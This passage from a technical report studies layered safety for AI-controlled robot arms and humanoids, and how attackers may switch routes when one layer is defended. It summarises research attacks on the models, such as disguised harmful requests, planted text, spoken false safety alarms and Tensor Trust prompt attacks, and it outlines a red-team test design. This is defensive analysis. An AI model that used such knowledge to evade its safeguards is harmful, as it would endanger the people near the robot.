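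*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this design. Its filter protects the robot's wrist and forearm, as well as its gripper, from collisions, and uses a camera to follow the obstacle if it moves. Both filters ran on π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, in simulated tabletop scenes.

| Filter and obstacles | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter | Completed with no collision, without → with filter |
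|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, still obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | Not reported |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
| Agarwal, stationary and moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

The AEGIS result seems solid. Agarwal, who has a competing design, reran AEGIS from its public code, using a different AI model to name the obstacle. The rerun had collisions in 30.75% of runs with still obstacles, almost the same as the original figure.

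In the last row of the table, collisions occurred in about 42% as many runs with the filter as without it, which gives a rough miss rate. The test counts any movement of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contacts between the robot and the obstacle count, the collision rate is 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it, for a miss rate of about 24%. A developer has to decide whether nudging a bottle counts as harm before using either miss rate.

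A physical robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. With so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

AEGIS increased the share of completed tasks because, without the filter, the robot often knocked over objects that then blocked its work. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, possibly because a filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, where the model may behave erratically. Agarwal found a similar problem with still obstacles. In a version of the filter without tracking, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed to finish rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

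Better sensing would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's tests with a moving obstacle, 46.0% of runs had a collision without the filter, 22.4% with it, and 18.4% with it when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it acted in steps rather than continuously. When it could find no safe command, it passed on the model's original one, although stopping would usually be safer for an arm bolted to a table.

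Both designs also rely on an AI model to choose what to protect. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's filter protected the wrong object because the AI model had named it incorrectly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains the filter itself to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. These filters reduced collisions, but robots whose filters worked from camera images still collided often when grabbing or wiping. Filters that received the obstacles' exact positions were more reliable.

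On a laptop processor, Agarwal's barrier step took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, compared with about 177 milliseconds for each call to the VLA model. The filter can therefore run on every movement command.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Runtime assurance goes further than correcting a command. It switches to a simpler controller when the main one is about to take the system outside the safe set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

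On a robot, the VLA model would take the pilot's place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in which a high-performance controller runs alongside a verified baseline controller. A monitor checks each command in three steps:

1. It predicts the robot's state after the command.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state.
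3. If the backup could still bring the robot to safety, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the gripper in the earlier example is 26 centimetres from the hand and the model commands it to continue at the same speed for another 0.1 seconds. That would leave 16 centimetres, but the gripper needs 25 to stop. The monitor rejects the command, and the backup brakes immediately, stopping the gripper 1 centimetre from the hand.

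The main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. A robot maker that updates its VLA model every few months must retest the model's refusals each time, but it doesn't have to retest a backup already verified to keep the arm within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues add that a developer still needs some confidence in the main controller. An unreliable controller would trigger the backup constantly, and operators might be tempted to switch the backup off.

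### Contact limits

A robot that works without a fence will sometimes touch people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits for this contact, and the 2025 standard for robot installations now contains such limits. IBF Solutions explains that the limits distinguish between clamping, such as trapping a hand against a table, and a brief push from which the person can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, while limits on total force matter most for broad surfaces such as the side of an arm.

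The 2016 specification allows 140 newtons on a clamped hand or chest and 65 on a clamped face. For a brief push, it doubles the limit for most parts of the body, but allows no such contact with the face. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. If F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot, the highest permitted speed is:

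v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

For a push to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m_H is 40 kilograms. These values allow an arm with an effective mass of 11 kilograms to move at up to 0.60 metres per second, and one of 4 kilograms at up to 0.93. The lighter arm can therefore move about 50% faster under the same limit, and a safety budget should include that benefit.

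The calculation assumes blunt contact, so it doesn't apply to an arm holding a knife. The pressure limits come from tests that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. A frail care-home resident may be injured at lower pressures.

### Proving that a safeguard is reliable

Functional-safety standards measure a stop circuit's reliability in dangerous failures per hour, meaning faults that leave it unable to act when needed. One standard grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and another by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 3.

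| Performance level | Equivalent SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Typical use in the 2025 robot standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | Safety functions of the weakest robots |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | Emergency stop |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Not a default for the functions above |

The levels for the two stops and for reduced speed are defaults. A designer can choose different levels after a more thorough risk assessment, which means more paperwork. The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, probably because it is a backup that works only if someone presses it in time.

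At these rates, larger fleets will have more failures. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper end of level d, fifty robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have one failure every five years. Fifty thousand robots would have 200 a year. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury would happen only if someone needed the safeguard before maintenance staff found the fault.

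Testing alone can hardly prove such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once per million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of testing without a failure, which would take one robot about 342 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, the number of duplicate channels, the faults that self-tests detect and the shared causes that can make several channels fail.

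Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, each failing dangerously ten times per million hours. If 2% of these failures come from a shared cause, the circuit loses both channels at once about 0.2 times per million hours, which is within level d. If the shared fraction is 10%, the rate is once per million hours, which is too high for level d. This calculation leaves out separate faults that overlap, which are rare if self-tests find the first fault quickly.

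Such calculations work well for relays and short programs because engineers know how these fail. They are much harder to apply to a large neural network, whose errors do not come from worn parts. This is a strong practical reason to keep AI models out of certified stop functions.

A limit with a high performance level can also have a high miss rate. Suppose a speed limit fails once per million hours and only an annual test reveals the fault. Over a year of 4,000 working hours, the limit would not work for 0.2% of the time on average. In the worked example, the physical limits missed 50% of harmful attempts, so nearly all the misses must be harm that the limits do not address. Upgrading from level d to level e would reduce the 0.2% but barely change the miss rate.

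### What the 2025 standard requires

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition it replaced. The design chapter in Part 1 is now about three times as long.

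The old edition set the same level, d, for the safety functions of all robots. The new one creates a Class I for robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. These need only level b, which makes their safeguards cheaper. Makers show that a robot belongs in this class by using a new test of its maximum force, which ANSI, the US standards institute, lists among the main changes. Nearly all other industrial robots are in Class II and usually need level d.

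The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on more than the robot. An arm that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a blade.

Several additions concern software. Makers must assess cyber threats and, where a threat could endanger people, protect the robot, for example with user authentication and encryption. Safety settings need checksums, short codes that show whether a setting has changed. The handbook must list each safety function's failure rate and response time, the share of faults its self-tests detect, and the number of faults it can have and still work. A developer buying an arm can use these figures directly in its own calculations.

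In September 2026, the European Union recognised both parts under its machinery rules, which affects makers' legal duties. But the standard does not cover many of the robots that developers hope to run with AI. It excludes healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). It therefore does not apply to the care-home robot that pours hot water, although a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots.

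### Stopping a robot that can fall

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes but leaves the power on. On an arm bolted to the floor, cutting the power usually makes the robot safer, because spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints. The 2025 standard requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails.

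A humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre rod that tips over from upright hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the reduced-speed limit for industrial robots. A humanoid whose knees buckle would fall differently, but the comparison shows why a speed limit on the motors cannot make such a stop safe. Locking the joints does not help either, because a rigid humanoid can still tip over.

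Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft. An aeroplane's backup controller has to fly in a safe circle because it cannot brake to a standstill as a car's can. A humanoid's backup could crouch, kneel or sit before cutting the power, which resembles a category 1 stop. The balance sensors, leg motors and battery would have to keep working until the robot was down, so they would become part of the safety function. Engineers would have to show that these parts meet the required level, which is far more work than certifying a switch that cuts the power. The robot would also need clear space to kneel in and a few seconds more than an arm needs.

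Barrier functions may help with parts of this task. Ames and colleagues describe a simulation in which barrier functions kept a two-legged robot's feet on stepping stones, where missing by a few centimetres would cause a fall. But the simulated robot had accurate information about the stones, and a humanoid stumbling in a crowded kitchen would not have such accurate information about its surroundings.

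In 2025, an ISO committee was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Until makers can certify against such a standard, they have to argue case by case that a humanoid's stop is safe. For now, a developer may get more protection from keeping people out of the robot's falling distance, or from giving the robot a wheeled base that stays upright without power, even when the arms are extended and carrying a load.

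### Harm from gentle movements

Speed and force limits do little against harm done gently, such as by slowly pouring hot water. They were switched on when Huang, Yang and colleagues' robot arm carried out most of the disguised harmful requests it received. Barrier filters use more information about the scene, but Taheri and colleagues note that they adjust the current action and do not reconsider the plan. A robot that turns on an oven, opens its door and leaves may make three safe movements that together cause a fire. The model or a plan check has to prevent that fire.

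Keep-out zones are also less suited to tasks that require contact. Agarwal limits the method to obstacles that the robot should never touch. A care robot has to touch the person it is washing or lifting, so its safety depends on how it touches them.

Tightening the limits eventually makes the robot useless. For example, a robot might make 10,000 half-metre movements a day. At 1 metre per second, each takes half a second, ignoring the time to speed up and slow down. At 250 millimetres per second, each takes two seconds, which adds more than four hours to the day's work. If the robot slows down only when someone is near, and someone is near 10% of the time, the extra time drops to 25 minutes. Sensors that detect people may therefore increase output enough to justify their cost, provided they are reliable enough to serve as part of the safeguard.

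### Keeping limits independent of the model and the network

Both VLA filters above ran on the same computer as the model, so by the definitions used here they belong to the middleware, even though they act on movements. Anyone who took over that computer could switch them off. In Agarwal's physical test, the filter and the model also relied on the same external camera. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) links the two more closely by basing its filter on the VLA model's attention, the internal signal that shows which parts of the image the model is using. This reduces computation, but an image that misleads the model may also mislead the filter.

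To keep working when the model and its computer fail, a limit needs separate sensors, a separate processor and settings that neither the model nor the network can change. A developer can test each of these.

| Requirement | Common weakness | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensing | The safeguard and the model use the same camera | Cover the model's camera and check that the safeguard still acts |
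| Separate processor | The limit is a program on the main computer | Crash the main computer during a movement and check that the robot stops safely |
| No write access | The main computer or the network can change the settings | Try to raise the speed limit with full control of the main computer |

Separate sensing is easiest for limits on speed and force, because sensors in the joints can measure both without a camera. Detecting people is harder. A laser scanner near the floor can do it without the model's images, but it may miss a person's arm reaching over a table.

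The separate processor has to check every command itself, even if the main computer reports that it has already done so. It can accept requests for a lower speed limit, because these can only slow the robot, but raising a limit should require a key or switch on the robot. Checksums reveal accidental changes to the settings, but an intruder who can rewrite both a setting and its checksum can hide the change. The SICK safety controller was separate hardware, but its default login left its settings open to intruders.

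Independence makes every robot more expensive, because it requires an extra processor and sensors, as well as visits to change settings by hand. A maker with a large fleet will be tempted to allow remote changes. One compromise is to let remote updates tighten the limits but not loosen them, although some repairs require loosening them.

A remote emergency stop works only if the operator's command reaches the robot, and on the Vision 60 an attacker could block that command. The safety processor should therefore check for a regular signal from the stop button and begin a safe stop when the signal is lost. An attacker who jams the signal can then halt the robot but cannot keep it moving. A humanoid must also end this stop safely on the ground.

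## Testing whether attackers move to a weaker layer

In the worked example, halving the model's miss rate prevented 1.5 harmful movements a year when attackers kept to their own routes, and none when they all came through the network. The value of a safeguard therefore depends partly on attacker substitution, which means attackers' switching to another route after a developer has defended the one they were using. Someone who says that attackers will "just go to the weakest layer" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

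- Another route exists. One recorded flaw or one demonstration can establish this.
- Researchers find the other route when someone tells them to look for it. This takes a test by skilled people who are free to change their approach.
- Real attackers switch to the other route after a developer adds a defence. This takes records of attacks from before and after the change.

### What the robot evidence supports

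The flaws in Unitree's robots and in several makers' vacuums show that there are ways around the model. RoboGuard's adaptive tests, Dorzhiev's disguised texts and Huang, Yang and colleagues' disguised requests show that researchers can get past a defence when they set out to. But those researchers could change only the wording of a request or planted text. They could not switch to attacking the network, so the tests could not have detected a move to another layer. VicOne's contest at DEF CON covered several layers, but the organisers set the challenges in advance, so a team that solved the one on robot messaging did not necessarily choose it because the model was too hard to fool.

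None of this shows real attackers switching layers. There have been few attacks to study, and as of 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Only a few of the papers they reviewed examined attacks that crossed from one layer to another. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on AI-controlled robots and related systems, but the records come from research papers. They warn that the number of papers on an attack route reflects how much attention researchers give it, not how likely an attack is. This lack of evidence doesn't justify assuming that attackers will keep targeting the same layer.

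### False alarms spoken to robots

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) looks at first like evidence that attackers move to a weaker layer. Steinberg and Gal tested, in simulation, how a robot that takes spoken commands responds to false safety alarms. The model received a transcript of the microphone's audio, a picture of the room and the current task. Developers want a robot to stop when it hears a warning, and an attacker can exploit this to keep it from working.

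The study covered four models and seven sets of standing instructions. Steinberg and Gal call all seven defences, although one adds no protection and serves as the baseline. The other six included instructions to ignore everything the model heard, to wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds, and to compare a warning with the camera image. The operator's orders reached the model in one of three ways: through the same microphone as everything else, through the microphone with a label marking the speaker as verified, or as text on a separate channel. Separate text worked best, with false alarms stopping the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% in the other two arrangements. These figures are averages over all the alarms and instructions.

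The table shows the effect of telling the model to ignore audio, tested with the five alarms that caused the most stops. "Any disruption" includes stops, calling a person for no reason, and acknowledging the alarm instead of doing the task.

| Model | Full stops, baseline → told to ignore audio | Any disruption, baseline → told to ignore audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% → 5.0% | 77.0% → 5.0% |
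| GPT-5 Nano | 70.4% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% → 30.0% | 45.0% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% → 10.0% | 96.0% → 98.0% |

On average, full stops fell by 56 percentage points, but other disruption rose by 25, offsetting about 44% of the improvement. Most of that rise came from Qwen3-VL, which typically replied that it had noted the alarm and then stalled. With this instruction, it often stalled even without an alarm, and the alarms added only 31.5 points to its disruption rate. For the other three models together, the rise in other disruption offset about 15% of the improvement.

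Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form disruption takes but don't prevent it. That fits Qwen3-VL but is too strong for Gemini 3 Flash, where disruption of every kind nearly disappeared. The conclusion fits better in four-turn conversations, where the model could see its own earlier replies. There, the instruction to ignore audio cut full stops to 0–16.5% but left disruption at 31–79%.

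The instruction also made the models respond less to genuine hazards, which may matter more than lost work. The study's measure of how much of this response remained fell below 7% on all four models, so a robot might well carry on while someone shouted that a hand was caught. Telling the model to act only on the registered operator's voice helped little. Full stops still averaged 57.8%, because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript. Steinberg and Gal recommend software that checks the voice before the transcript reaches the model. This might avoid the trade-off, but they tested only instructions.

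In this study, the attacker plays the same sounds to the same microphone before and after the defence, and the failure occurs in the model both times. Only the model's response changes, from stopping to stalling or ignoring real warnings. The harm changes form but stays within one layer, so a developer should count the change as a side effect of the defence. It would be substitution if the attacker abandoned the microphone and, for example, jammed the robot's network connection.

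### Hijackings after metal detectors

Terrorism, payment fraud and ordinary crime have long records of what real attackers did after someone blocked their usual method. A simple ratio makes the cases easier to compare:

share displaced = increase in harm on other routes ÷ decrease in harm on the defended route

A ratio of 0 means that no attackers switch routes. At 1, the defence doesn't reduce total harm, and above 1, total harm increases. The ratio is negative if harm through the undefended routes also decreases, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

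American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. A count of hijackings cannot show whether the hijackers turned to something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore analysed several types of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Their method combines two standard techniques, and its general form is:

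yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + Bzₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, and the A terms capture how each number depends on the numbers for all types in earlier quarters. The variable zₜ is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards, so B estimates how much the policy changed the number of attacks of each type. The constant c sets the usual level, and eₜ is the part of yₜ that the other terms don't account for.

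Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an account of the work, describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks such as kidnappings, which makes the share displaced about 1 by number of incidents.

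Incident counts can also understate the harm. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking facilities to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

This evidence lacks a comparison group. Most airports adopted the detectors, so anything else that changed terrorists' behaviour in the same years could distort the estimate. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings, but there "may" be displacement to other attacks. *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, which examined what made new hijacking attempts more or less likely, also found fewer attempts after the detectors were introduced. It followed only hijackings,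 so it could not test whether attackers switched to other methods.

### Card fraud after chip cards

Data on payment fraud are better because banks record the losses by type. Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards between about 2004 and 2006. The chip makes a card hard to copy and the PIN makes a stolen one hard to use, but neither protects purchases made online or by telephone. The table draws on *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) and *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). The approximate figures follow from percentages in the earlier paper.

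| Losses on UK cards | 2004 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | about £129m | £47.6m | £24.2m |
| Lost or stolen cards | about £113m | £44.2m | £92.5m |
| Remote purchases | about £150m | about £226m | £409.4m |

From 2004 to 2010, losses fell by about £150 million on the two types of card fraud that chips and PINs were meant to prevent, while remote losses rose by about £76 million, so roughly half of the reduction was displaced. Online shopping grew enormously between 2004 and 2017, and remote fraud would have grown with it in any case. The same calculation for that longer period counts this growth as displacement. It shows remote losses rising about twice as much as the other losses fell, which would mean that chip cards had done more harm than good. Measured against spending, total card fraud halved, from 14 pence per £100 in 2004 to 7 pence in 2017. Displacement on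 robots could be overstated in the same way if the fleet or its use is growing.

Remote fraud also fell once banks added defences against it. Its share of French card fraud rose from 25% in 2006 to almost 54% in 2009. By 2017, 98% of French cardholders had a stronger way to prove their identity online, and total card fraud fell by nearly 10% that year. British remote fraud also fell in 2017, but online banking fraud rose by about 19%. Britain also began to count cases in which criminals trick customers into sending them money, which came to £236 million. King suggests that online and telephone banking may have become easier targets than cards, though the figures cannot show whether the same criminals moved.

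In Australia, shops installed chip readers two or three years before cash machines were required to have them. Counterfeit fraud rose for a time because criminals could still use copied cards at the machines. It fell sharply in 2017, after the deadline for cash machines had passed.

In the United States, which began changing over in 2015, a short comparison can mislead because remote fraud was already rising. Between 2015 and 2016, the in-person fraud rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 and the remote rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7, which suggests that fraud moved to remote payments. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, examined debit cards over a longer period. On the networks that include Visa and Mastercard, the remote rate rose by more than 2 cents in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it.

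Hayashi offers two explanations for the missing surge. American companies had already adopted fairly good protection for remote payments by 2015, and criminals had little reason to leave in-person fraud because it was still possible. American cards still had a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy, and many purchases needed no PIN. Figures from the Kansas City Fed support the second explanation. Counterfeit fraud on the same debit networks was 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021, compared with around 0.1 in France and Australia. A robot maker that sees no attackers switching after it adds a defence should therefore check that the defence actually closed the original route.

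### Crime that did not move

Reviews of crime prevention find much less displacement than the hijacking study did. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and surveillance, many of which checked for displacement in more than one way. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and signs of a diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's targets, in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

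The 26% is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it cannot be used directly in a budget as the share of crime displaced. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a US research centre, says that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and advises treating the percentages as a general guide. Nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to another place. A change of method, which is closest to a change of layer on a robot, appeared in 11 of 49 checks (22%). *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a later review of 43 studies in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

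*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced crime there, with no evidence that offenders moved to bank robbery or other robbery. When police cracked down on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, the benefits spread to the surrounding areas. One explanation is that offenders learn that a measure exists but not how far it extends. A robot maker could benefit in the same way if attackers cannot tell which of its robots have the new protection. The center adds that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to another district or to crimes that people seldom report, so the true rates of displacement may be higher.

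### How far the comparison reaches

The centre says displacement depends on motivation, familiarity with other methods, and opportunity. These factors help to tell whether a robot's attackers will behave like the terrorists or like the casual thieves. People who want money tend to look for another target that pays, while people acting out of anger often stop once the situation changes. A criminal who wants to halt warehouse robots for ransom therefore has a reason to try attacking through the network if an attack through the microphone fails. A care-home resident who wants to use a robot to scald a neighbour may give up, or may pick up the kettle instead, which no robot safeguard can prevent.

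Attackers will probably first try something close to what they already know. Someone whose harmful request fails will probably reword it, which is still an attack on the model layer. Attacking the network instead would take skills and access that the care-home resident probably lacks, while a stranger on the internet may have no way to speak to the robot. Card criminals could switch more easily, because a stolen card number works on any website that does not ask for further proof.

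Attackers who can buy or copy a tool do not need the skill to make one. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews police action against websites that flood a chosen target with internet traffic for a fee. Past action often reduced attacks only briefly, and some customers moved to other sites. A few thousand pounds' worth of online advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal appeared to keep British demand flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements did.

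A tool can also spread quickly when it works on many targets. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 563,349 attack records from the online game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for an AI model to guard a pretend bank account, and tried to persuade the model to let them into other players' accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. Within a week, they had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. After players changed a beaten defence, the success rate of attacks of the same kind against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

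The game is unusual because it recorded what real people did against AI defences, but players could attack only through text, so they couldn't switch layers. It does suggest that a successful attack on one robot will soon be used on others with the same weakness. Robots of the same model usually share software, so one tool may work on the whole fleet. That makes the effort of learning to attack a new layer easier to justify than it would be for a single shop or house.

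### A test with a free choice of route

A developer can measure switching directly by hiring people to attack the whole robot. Suppose a maker wants to know what will happen if it adds message authentication to a robot arm. The test could run as follows:

1. Give each tester the same goal, such as making the arm push a foam block into a dummy's face. The arm works inside a fence with an independent stop, and nobody else is in the room.
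2. Let testers use any route that a real attacker could reach, including speech, planted text, the network, the phone app and the sensors. Tell them only what a real attacker could find out.
3. Give everyone the same budget, for example 40 hours and $1,000 for equipment.
4. Record every route in the order the tester tries it, the hours and money spent on it, and the reason for giving it up.
5. Add authentication to an otherwise identical robot and repeat the test with fresh testers.

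Fresh testers are necessary because the first group has already learned the robot's weaknesses. If the same people succeeded by another route, the developer could not tell whether the defence had made them switch or whether they had found the new route through practice. Randomly assigning testers to the two versions, and testing both in the same weeks, also avoids bias from one group being more skilled or having newer tools.

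Testers also need different backgrounds. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) presents a mathematical model of layered defences in which the number, skill and diversity of attackers all matter, and similar attackers are easier to defend against. Twenty specialists in fooling language models might never attack the network, and the developer would wrongly conclude that attackers don't switch layers.

The records should describe a route by where the attacker got in, not by where the harm appeared. Otherwise, every successful attack would look like an attack on the motors. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first boundary that the attacker compromises. Writing down the expected effect before the test starts also helps. Bodeau and Graubart (2013), in a report for the research organisation MITRE, offer a vocabulary for stating such hypotheses about attackers.

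The following results are invented. Each tester stops after the first success.

| Outcome | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the network | 12 | 2 |
| Succeeded with a harmful request | 2 | 7 |
| Ran out of budget | 6 | 11 |
| Total testers | 20 | 20 |

Successes through the network fell by 10 and successes with requests rose by 5, so the share displaced is 0.5. The order in which people tried the routes helps explain the rise. If five of the seven who succeeded with a request had first tried the network and given up, they switched because of the defence. If all seven had started with requests, the rise would have come from differences between the groups.

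Paid testers have a goal, time and a reason to keep going, so they will probably switch routes more readily than most real attackers. The test is therefore strong evidence that people can find another route, but weaker evidence of what real attackers would do. To learn more about real attackers, a developer could put decoys on the internet that look like robots and offer several ways in. *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023) did this with eight ordinary decoy computers and separated attackers who tried only one service from those who tried several. A manufacturer that releases updates in stages could also check whether robots with the new defence face more attempted attacks on other routes than robots still waiting for it.

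### How many trials are enough

The invented results are good evidence that authentication protects the network. If authentication had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as 12 against 2 only about twice in a thousand tests. The evidence that attackers moved is much weaker, since chance would produce a gap as large as 2 against 7 about one time in eight. The drop in total successes from 14 to 9 is also uncertain. The developer would need about 60 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, from 70% to 45%. At 40 hours per tester, that is 4,800 hours of skilled work.

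A developer can learn more from a small group of testers by comparing how long each one needs to succeed than by comparing only how many succeed. If the median time rises from 10 hours to 30, the defence has slowed attackers down even if most testers still get through. The developer must count testers who ran out of time as needing more than 40 hours, because leaving them out would make the better-defended robot look easier to attack than it is.

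The upper limits given earlier for tests with no successful attacks come from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts with no success | Success rate could still be as high as |
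|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by the same person rarely are. If five testers make 20 attempts each and the correlation ρ between one person's attempts is 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (20 − 1)ρ, or 10.5. The 100 attempts then count as fewer than 10 independent ones, and the success rate could be as high as 27%. In Dorzhiev's test, for instance, another hundred tries with one of the 17 disguises that never worked would have revealed nothing about the two that did. Adding testers with different ideas therefore helps more than further attempts by the same people.

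Attackers who can keep trying are also likely to succeed eventually, even at a success rate of 3% per attempt. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

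## Calculating how to divide the budget

A developer that pays for all three layers should spend its next dollar on the layer where it most reduces expected harm, after accounting for how attackers will respond. The calculation is simpler for accidents because there is no attacker to adapt to the defences.

### The rule for a single owner

To compare accidents with attacks, the developer needs a common unit. If w is the harm from an average successful attack divided by the harm from an average accident, the expected harm per year, measured in accidents, is:

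H = accidents + w × successful attacks

The developer can then value any purchase in four steps:

1. Work out the success rate of each route with the purchase in place.
2. Move the attackers who can switch to the route that now suits them best.
3. Recalculate H.
4. Divide the fall in H by the cost of the purchase.

A planner can divide the budget by repeatedly buying the safeguard that removes the most harm per dollar, recalculating after each purchase. If the planner can spend in small amounts, the last dollar spent on each safeguard will end up removing the same amount of harm. Zhuang and Bier (2007) derive this condition in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* for a government that divides money between defenses against terrorism and defenses against natural disasters, which do not adapt.

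The second step can reduce the value of a purchase to zero. On the robot with invented miss rates, 3% of harmful requests and 45% of false network messages succeed. Better authentication helps until its miss rate falls from 90% to 6%, when network attacks also succeed 3% of the time. If authentication improves further, attackers who can choose freely will turn to requests, so the developer has to strengthen both routes together. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025), which uses data on school shootings, reaches a similar result. Its model splits the money so that a strategic attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another, whereas random risks call for more spending on the outer layers.

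### Models of attackers who respond

Most of the theory comes from research on terrorism. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who chooses one to attack. An earlier report with the same title (Bier, 2005) points out that the model also works for different types of attack on a single asset, so it can represent the different ways to attack a robot.

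An attack on location i succeeds with probability pᵢ. More spending on that location lowers pᵢ, with diminishing returns, but never to zero. A success is worth aᵢ to the attacker and costs the defender dᵢ. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the location with the highest aᵢpᵢ. The defender has to estimate the values of aᵢ, and minimises:

expected loss = Σ dᵢ × pᵢ × (probability that the attacker chooses i)

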